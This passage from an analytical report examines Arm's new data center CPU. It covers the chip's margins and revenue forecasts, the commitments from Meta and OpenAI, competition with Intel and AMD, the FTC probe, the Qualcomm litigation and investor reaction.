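Arm expects to keep a much smaller share of each chip sale than of its licence and royalty revenue, which has almost no production costs. At a gross margin of 40%, in line with July's forecast for the first chip, $2 billion of chip sales would leave $800 million after production costs. At 30%, the bottom of November's range, they would leave $600 million.

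It's unclear whether the forecast fell. StatementDog's *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarises the May forecast as a little over 30%, while management said in July that its earlier forecast had been in the high 30s or low 40s. Some of the difference may come from rounding or loose summaries. But costs are a real risk. Arm said in July that it was still working out how to reflect suppliers' price increases in its own prices, and in November that memory and other supply costs could reduce margins.

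The profit should still be worthwhile for Arm because it has already hired many of the engineers. StatementDog reports that the extra team has only a few dozen people and that management expected the chip business to make an operating profit in its next fiscal year.

Arm forecasts that by fiscal 2031, the year ending in March 2031, chips will bring in about $15 billion a year at a gross margin of at least 50%. It expects another $10 billion from its older business of licences and royalties, at a gross margin of 99%. Chips would bring in most of the revenue, but at a 50% margin they would earn about $7.5 billion of gross profit, compared with $9.9 billion from licences and royalties.

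The growth rates Child gave in March were too low to reach $15 billion. He started from about $1 billion in fiscal 2028 and expected sales to roughly double in each of the next two years, then slightly more than double in fiscal 2031. Two doublings give $4 billion in fiscal 2030, so sales would have to nearly quadruple the following year. Starting from $1.9 billion in fiscal 2028, three doublings give $15.2 billion. The higher near-term demand therefore makes the long-term forecast more consistent, provided Arm can secure the supply.

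Fifteen billion dollars would still be a huge amount for a new supplier. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's 2025 server processor sales at $16.8 billion. At $2,000 per chip, Arm would need to sell 7.5 million CPUs a year to reach that $15 billion. Arm expects later versions to have more cores and cost more. If the average price doubled, 3.75 million would be enough. AMD and Intel together sold just under 20 million comparable processors in 2025.

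Arm expects the market to grow too. In March it forecast that yearly data center CPU sales would exceed $100 billion by fiscal 2031, and $15 billion would be at most 15% of that. By July, Child cited outside estimates of about $220 billion and said Arm's sales could be much higher if it kept the same share. He also cited estimates that wafer and memory capacity would grow by 70% to 100% as supply loosened in 2028 and 2029. Even if the price per chip doubled, Arm would need about four times as many chips in fiscal 2031 as in fiscal 2028, so it would probably have to win capacity from other chipmakers as well.

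Customers have committed to much less than this forecast requires. The commitments Awad described in March cover the first two generations, and Arm plans to have samples of the second in 2027. If Arm releases a new chip every year, most sales in fiscal 2031 would come from the third generation or later, which customers were still helping to define.

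## What does the two companies' commitment signal?

Meta and OpenAI are among the largest buyers of computing, so even a small order from them can show where large buyers are heading. Their commitments could mean that Arm is displacing x86 in large data centers, or only that big buyers want another supplier. They could also mean that Arm can sell chips without losing the companies that license its designs, and that well-known customers will attract others.

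### Arm's share at the top hyperscalers

Arm's own figures for the largest cloud companies are the best evidence that it is displacing x86. 凤凰网科技 reported that in November Arm put its share of the server market among top hyperscalers at 15% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025, and expected it to exceed 60% by the end of 2026.

These figures probably cover only new purchases. In 2025, Arm described the measure as its share of the CPUs "deployed by top hyperscalers". If a company replaced a fifth of its CPUs in a year, entirely with Arm ones, Arm's share of its CPUs in service would rise by at most 20 percentage points. A jump of 35 points is much easier to explain if Arm counts only CPUs added that year. A company could therefore have bought mostly Arm CPUs in 2025 and still run mostly x86 ones.

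The share is also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figure, which gives x86 almost 90% of the whole server CPU market that year. If Arm had half of the top hyperscalers' purchases but only about a tenth of the market, those companies would have bought only about a fifth of all server CPUs, and they almost certainly bought more. TrendForce and Arm probably count different chips. TrendForce may leave out some of the CPUs that cloud companies design for themselves, or those inside Nvidia's racks.

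Arm attributes its gains to Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt and Nvidia's platforms. The AGI CPU did not contribute to those gains, since its commercial deliveries start in 2027.

Nvidia's contribution shows how Arm's share can rise without x86 losing its existing work. Suppose a cloud company buys 80,000 x86 CPUs and 20,000 Arm CPUs for its ordinary servers, and then adds Nvidia racks with 60,000 Grace CPUs. Arm's share rises from 20% to 50%, although the company still buys 80,000 x86 CPUs and hasn't moved any websites or databases off x86. Intel and AMD do lose potential sales, because they might have supplied the head nodes if Nvidia had not made its own.

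In July, Arm also cited a finding by the research firm IDC that spending on Arm-based accelerated servers had nearly doubled in two quarters and passed spending on x86 ones. Accelerators make up most of such a server's price, so when Nvidia pairs its own Arm-based CPU with its GPUs, the cost of the GPUs counts towards Arm's total too. *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs* (Takahashi, 2026) credits Nvidia in its headline for Arm's lead in this category.

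Software migration is better evidence of displacement because it moves work from x86 chips to Arm chips. By late 2025, Google had moved more than 30,000 applications to Arm, including Gmail and YouTube. It had more than 100,000 in total and planned to move most of them. Burke writes that Graviton accounts for over half of CPU demand at Amazon's cloud division.

Meta's commitment adds a large company without its own Arm CPU to this movement, but the quantity is small. Total shipments of Neoverse cores passed 1.5 billion by July, with the last 500 million shipped in nine months. At $2,000 each, $2 billion would buy a million AGI CPUs. Those would contain 136 million cores, which is what Arm's licensees ship in about two and a half months.

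### How Intel and AMD have responded

Intel and AMD are responding with more cores. Burke lists AMD's Venice, with up to 256 cores and a claimed 70% gain over the previous generation, and Intel's Clearwater Forest, with 288 small, efficient cores. Intel also scheduled Diamond Rapids, a chip with larger cores, for 2026. Both companies offer about twice as many cores per chip as Arm, though at different speeds and power levels.

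AMD also agrees with Arm about where demand is going. According to an analyst on Arm's earnings call, AMD used its investor day in July to forecast a $220 billion CPU market by the end of the decade, with agents as the largest part. AMD has also moved closer to Meta. The two companies are working together on later EPYC chips, and Meta's GPU order gives it the right to acquire AMD shares.

Intel and AMD have had little trouble selling server chips. Both planned to raise prices early in 2026 because they couldn't meet demand. So x86 seems to be losing share of new purchases at the largest buyers while its makers sell nearly everything they can produce. It would be clearer that Arm is displacing x86 if Intel or AMD had unsold chips while Arm's customers kept buying, but the shortage makes that impossible to test for now.

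### A cheap second source

A simpler explanation of Meta's decision is that it wants more suppliers. It committed to CPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Arm and Amazon between February and April 2026, and Janardhan called diversification a strategic imperative.

The AGI CPU is a cheap way to diversify. Arm expects the chip to bring in up to $2 billion from all customers over two fiscal years. Even if Meta bought every chip, the total would equal about 1.4% of the $135 billion to $145 billion it plans to invest in 2026.

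A second supplier can save a customer money even if the customer buys little from it. Suppose Meta spends $4 billion a year on x86 CPUs, a figure chosen only for illustration, and gets a 5% discount because it could credibly switch to Arm. It would save $200 million a year, enough to pay many engineers to move its software to Arm. This motive could bring Arm customers but limit its sales, because a customer that mainly wants a better price from AMD needs to buy only enough Arm chips to make its threat to switch believable.

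In 2026, however, the threat wasn't very believable, because AMD and Intel could sell their chips to other buyers and Arm was struggling to find capacity for its second billion dollars of orders. The threat is more believable for later years, since Meta has planned several generations of chips with Arm, and Arm expects supply to loosen in 2028 and 2029. Meta may therefore be preparing for negotiations over future chips.

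Adding Arm also gives Meta less protection against supply problems than the number of brands suggests, because TSMC makes both Arm's chip and AMD's Venice. Burke warns that all the major AI chip companies are competing for TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity. Venice uses TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process, so a shortage on one process need not stop production on the other, but an earthquake in Taiwan could stop both. Intel's Clearwater Forest would be a better hedge against that, because it uses Intel's own 18A process.

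Moving to Arm's instruction set would also leave Meta dependent on Arm in a different way. Meta could choose among the AGI CPU, Graviton and Vera, but as Burke points out, Arm earns something from any of them. If Arm raised its royalties, all three could become more expensive. The risk is modest, since doubling a 5% royalty on Child's $1,000 chip would add $50.

The diversification argument is harder to test for OpenAI. The company buys accelerators from several suppliers, but its choice of AMD for Jalapeño's first hosts shows that it will pick a familiar supplier when time is short.

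### Is the AGI CPU like a Surface laptop?

Zuhair's *ARM's CEO Rene Haas Says the 'AGI CPU' Will Bite* quotes a WIRED interview in which Haas compared Arm's chip with Microsoft's Surface laptops and Google's Pixel phones. HP, Dell and Lenovo still sell Windows laptops even though Microsoft sells Surface, and Samsung still makes Android phones. Haas argued that the AGI CPU benefits Nvidia too, because two good Arm chips strengthen Arm's software ecosystem, and that the result is "not great for Intel and AMD".

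The large licensees have behaved more or less as Haas predicted:

| Company | Own Arm-based server CPU | Moves since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Graviton | Agreed to rent Meta tens of millions of Graviton5 cores |
| Google | Axion | Made Axion the head node for its newest accelerators |
| Microsoft | Cobalt | Expanded its Cobalt 200 cloud service |
| Nvidia | Grace, Vera | Started producing Vera and introduced a PC chip based on an Arm Compute Subsystem |
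| Qualcomm | Dragonfly C1000, planned | Announced its entry into AI data center CPUs and took Arm to trial |

Arm has not named any of the five as an AGI CPU customer. But in July it said some of the largest hyperscalers had renewed long-term licences and secured access to its future designs. By November, the yearly value of its licence contracts had reached $1.79 billion, up 12% from a year earlier.

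Surface is a poor comparison in one respect, because Arm expects chips to be its largest source of revenue by fiscal 2031, not a showcase for other companies' products. Arm also works closely with licensees as they design their chips, and Zuhair suggests that they may now hesitate to share their plans. A laptop maker that buys Windows has less reason to worry about sharing its plans with Microsoft.

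Losing licensees could be expensive for Arm. In Child's example of a $1,000 chip, Arm would make $300 to $400 from an early AGI CPU and $50 to $100 in royalties from a licensee's chip. Arm would therefore make as much from one AGI CPU as from three to eight licensed chips. If selling a million of its own chips led it to lose more than eight million licensed ones, it would be worse off anywhere in these ranges. Nothing like that has happened, but a licensee that decided in 2026 to leave might not ship a replacement for years.

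The main alternative is RISC-V, the open instruction set that Meta's MTIA chips already use. Electronic Specifier's *RISC-V v Arm* puts the number of RISC-V cores in use at 20 billion by the end of 2025, and reports that Arm now counts RISC-V among its biggest competitors. About 30% of those cores are in connected devices such as sensors and appliances, so the total is a weak guide to how widely servers use RISC-V. A cloud company that left Arm would have to port its server software again. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may be staying with Arm because leaving is difficult, whatever they think of the AGI CPU.

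Analysts have also asked how much of the market the licensees leave for Arm. Burke thought the licensees might press Arm not to sell to rival cloud companies, which would limit Arm to newer AI operators and projects such as OpenAI's Stargate. Oracle's interest is some evidence against this, since Oracle competes with Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing.

On the July call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that Nvidia, Amazon and Google each design their CPUs to go with their own accelerators, and asked whether that limited a company selling only a CPU. Haas cited Google's use of Axion as proof that Arm works with custom accelerators. But Axion is Google's own chip, so the example supports Arya's point at least as well. Haas also mentioned NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's scheme for connecting other companies' chips to its own, which could let an Arm CPU work directly with Nvidia's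 GPUs. Arm had nothing to announce.

### Regulators and Qualcomm

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Arm. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the agency wanted to know whether Arm would refuse other companies CPU licences or give them worse ones. DIGITIMES's *Arm faces US antitrust probe* adds that the FTC notified Arm early in 2026, after Arm said it would make its own processors.

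But the dispute predates the chip. Qualcomm complained about Arm to the FTC, the European Commission and South Korea's competition authority in 2025. The Korean authority raided Arm's Seoul office that November, according to Tom's Hardware's *US FTC reportedly launches antitrust probe into Arm*. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and Haas had promised in March that Arm's own designers would get nothing earlier than licensees. The FTC is essentially asking whether Arm will keep that promise, and whether the designs it licenses will be as good as those it keeps for itself.

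Qualcomm has also fought Arm in court twice. The first case concerned processors from Nuvia, which Qualcomm had bought. In December 2024, a jury found that Qualcomm's licence covered them, and the judge let that finding stand. Reuters' *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute* (2025) reported that Arm would appeal. After the ruling, Qualcomm (2025) said its second lawsuit concerned, among other things, Arm's attempts to put its own products ahead of its partners'.

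In the second case, a federal jury in Delaware found on 13 October 2026 that Arm had breached Qualcomm's licence and deliberately interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. Qualcomm had accused Arm of withholding software patches and the tools Qualcomm needed to check its processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $1 for each of the two claims and rejected the other four. Arm had argued that Qualcomm couldn't show significant financial harm.

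*Qualcomm awarded $2 in battle against Arm* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the interference took place in 2024. Arm was probably already designing the AGI CPU by then, but the verdict doesn't establish that Arm acted in order to sell Meta its own chip, or that Qualcomm and Meta were discussing a server CPU. If they were, Meta's choice would be slightly weaker evidence that Arm had the best offer, because Arm would have made a rival's offer less attractive. Meta's other large CPU deals, with AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, suggest that it still had plenty of alternatives to compare.

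The $2 may matter less than the royalties at stake. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elmarasztalták az Armot a Qualcomm elleni perben* (2026) reports that Qualcomm wants to use the breach to invoke a clause that would free it from royalties for five years, under a licence that runs until 2033. Tom's Hardware says the judge could still grant this. Arm's shares fell only 1% after the trial, so investors either thought a royalty suspension unlikely or had expected something worse.

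Even Qualcomm hasn't left Arm, as its planned Dragonfly C1000 will use Arm's instruction set while competing with the AGI CPU. So Arm can apparently sell chips without driving licensees away in the short run, although Qualcomm shows that a licensee can stay and still be very hostile.

### Do Meta and OpenAI bring in others?

Customers that joined after the launch haven't publicly cited Meta or OpenAI as a reason. When Oracle's cloud division joined in June, Thiagarajan cited Oracle's own experience with Arm-based servers and its customer Uber. Awad listed Meta and OpenAI in the paragraph before Thiagarajan's comments. Arm named Verda in the same list without explaining Verda's decision. Ramirez described Verda's plans to run the chip beside Nvidia systems. Arm didn't name the new American and Chinese customers it mentioned in July, so their reasons are unknown.

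Public statements are weak evidence of whether the two companies' commitment swayed other buyers, because few executives would announce that a competitor's purchase influenced their own. Those buyers might still have asked Meta's engineers about the chip in private. Arm uses the two companies' names, as Haas did when he described the chip's uses to analysts in July.

Meta's engineering work, as well as its reputation, can help later customers. Meta has tuned widely used software for Arm's cores and shared the changes, and it promised to publish its board and rack designs. A smaller company that adopts these saves some of the work Meta has done. But Amazon did much of this earlier. SAP became interested in Arm's chip after moving its database to Amazon's Graviton chips, and Oracle already rented out Arm-based servers. For ordinary business software, Amazon's example may well have mattered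 more than Meta's.

The CPU shortage could also explain the new customers. A company that couldn't get enough x86 processors in 2026 would have looked at Arm's chips whether or not Meta had bought any. Meta's influence would be much clearer if another large operator ordered racks based on Meta's design after supply had eased.

Few companies closely resemble Meta and OpenAI, which design their own accelerators but not their own CPUs. Amazon and Google design both, and most smaller companies design neither. Even if Meta and OpenAI are very happy with the chip, their experience will be most useful to accelerator makers such as Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions, which signed up at the same time.

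### Investors and analysts

Zuhair wrote that Arm's launch-day forecast of $15 billion a year pleased investors, but he doubted that Arm could secure enough of TSMC's capacity and questioned how well it could compete with its customers. Burke, writing two days after the launch, thought Arm had an unusual advantage in earning both royalties and chip revenue, but he was much more cautious about performance. He wrote that the claim of twice the output per rack "remains a thesis rather than a procurement mandate" until buyers such as Meta and OpenAI publish measurements from working data centers. He expected that to take 12 to 18 months, which would be between March and September 2027.

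By mid-May, Arm's shares had risen 82.3% since the start of the year, far more than the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chip company shares, according to Korea Economic Daily's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe Into Arm Over Alleged CPU License Monopoly*. The AGI CPU was probably one reason, but the figure covers almost three months before the launch, and investors were keen on AI chips in general.

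After that, good news about the chip didn't reliably lift the shares. They fell in July even though Arm reported rising demand, because it expected weaker royalties from smartphones, according to ServerNews' *Arm объявила о растущем спросе на её процессор для ЦОД* (2026). They fell about 3.5% in after-hours trading on 4 November, when Arm announced the first purchase orders. wallstreetONLINE's *27 Prozent mehr Umsatz* (2026) blames a disappointing outlook. 羅 (2026), in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*, compares the results with what analysts had expected:

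| | Actual or forecast by Arm | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September | $1,443 million | $1,380 million |
| Licence and other revenue | $773 million | $625 million |
| Royalties | $670 million | $721 million |
| Revenue forecast, October–December | $1,540 million | $1,530 million |

Royalties were 7% below expectations, which Arm blamed on high memory prices hurting smartphone sales. Data center royalties had doubled over the year. The fall in November is therefore poor evidence that investors doubted Meta's or OpenAI's commitment. It more likely reflects Arm's continued dependence on phones and the already high expectations for a company whose chip had yet to bring in significant revenue.

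Goldman Sachs kept its "sell" rating and a target price of $160, arguing that Arm's weak royalties offset its strong licensing. Two of the three things it expected investors to watch next were about smartphones and royalties, and the third was whether Arm could get enough AGI CPUs made.
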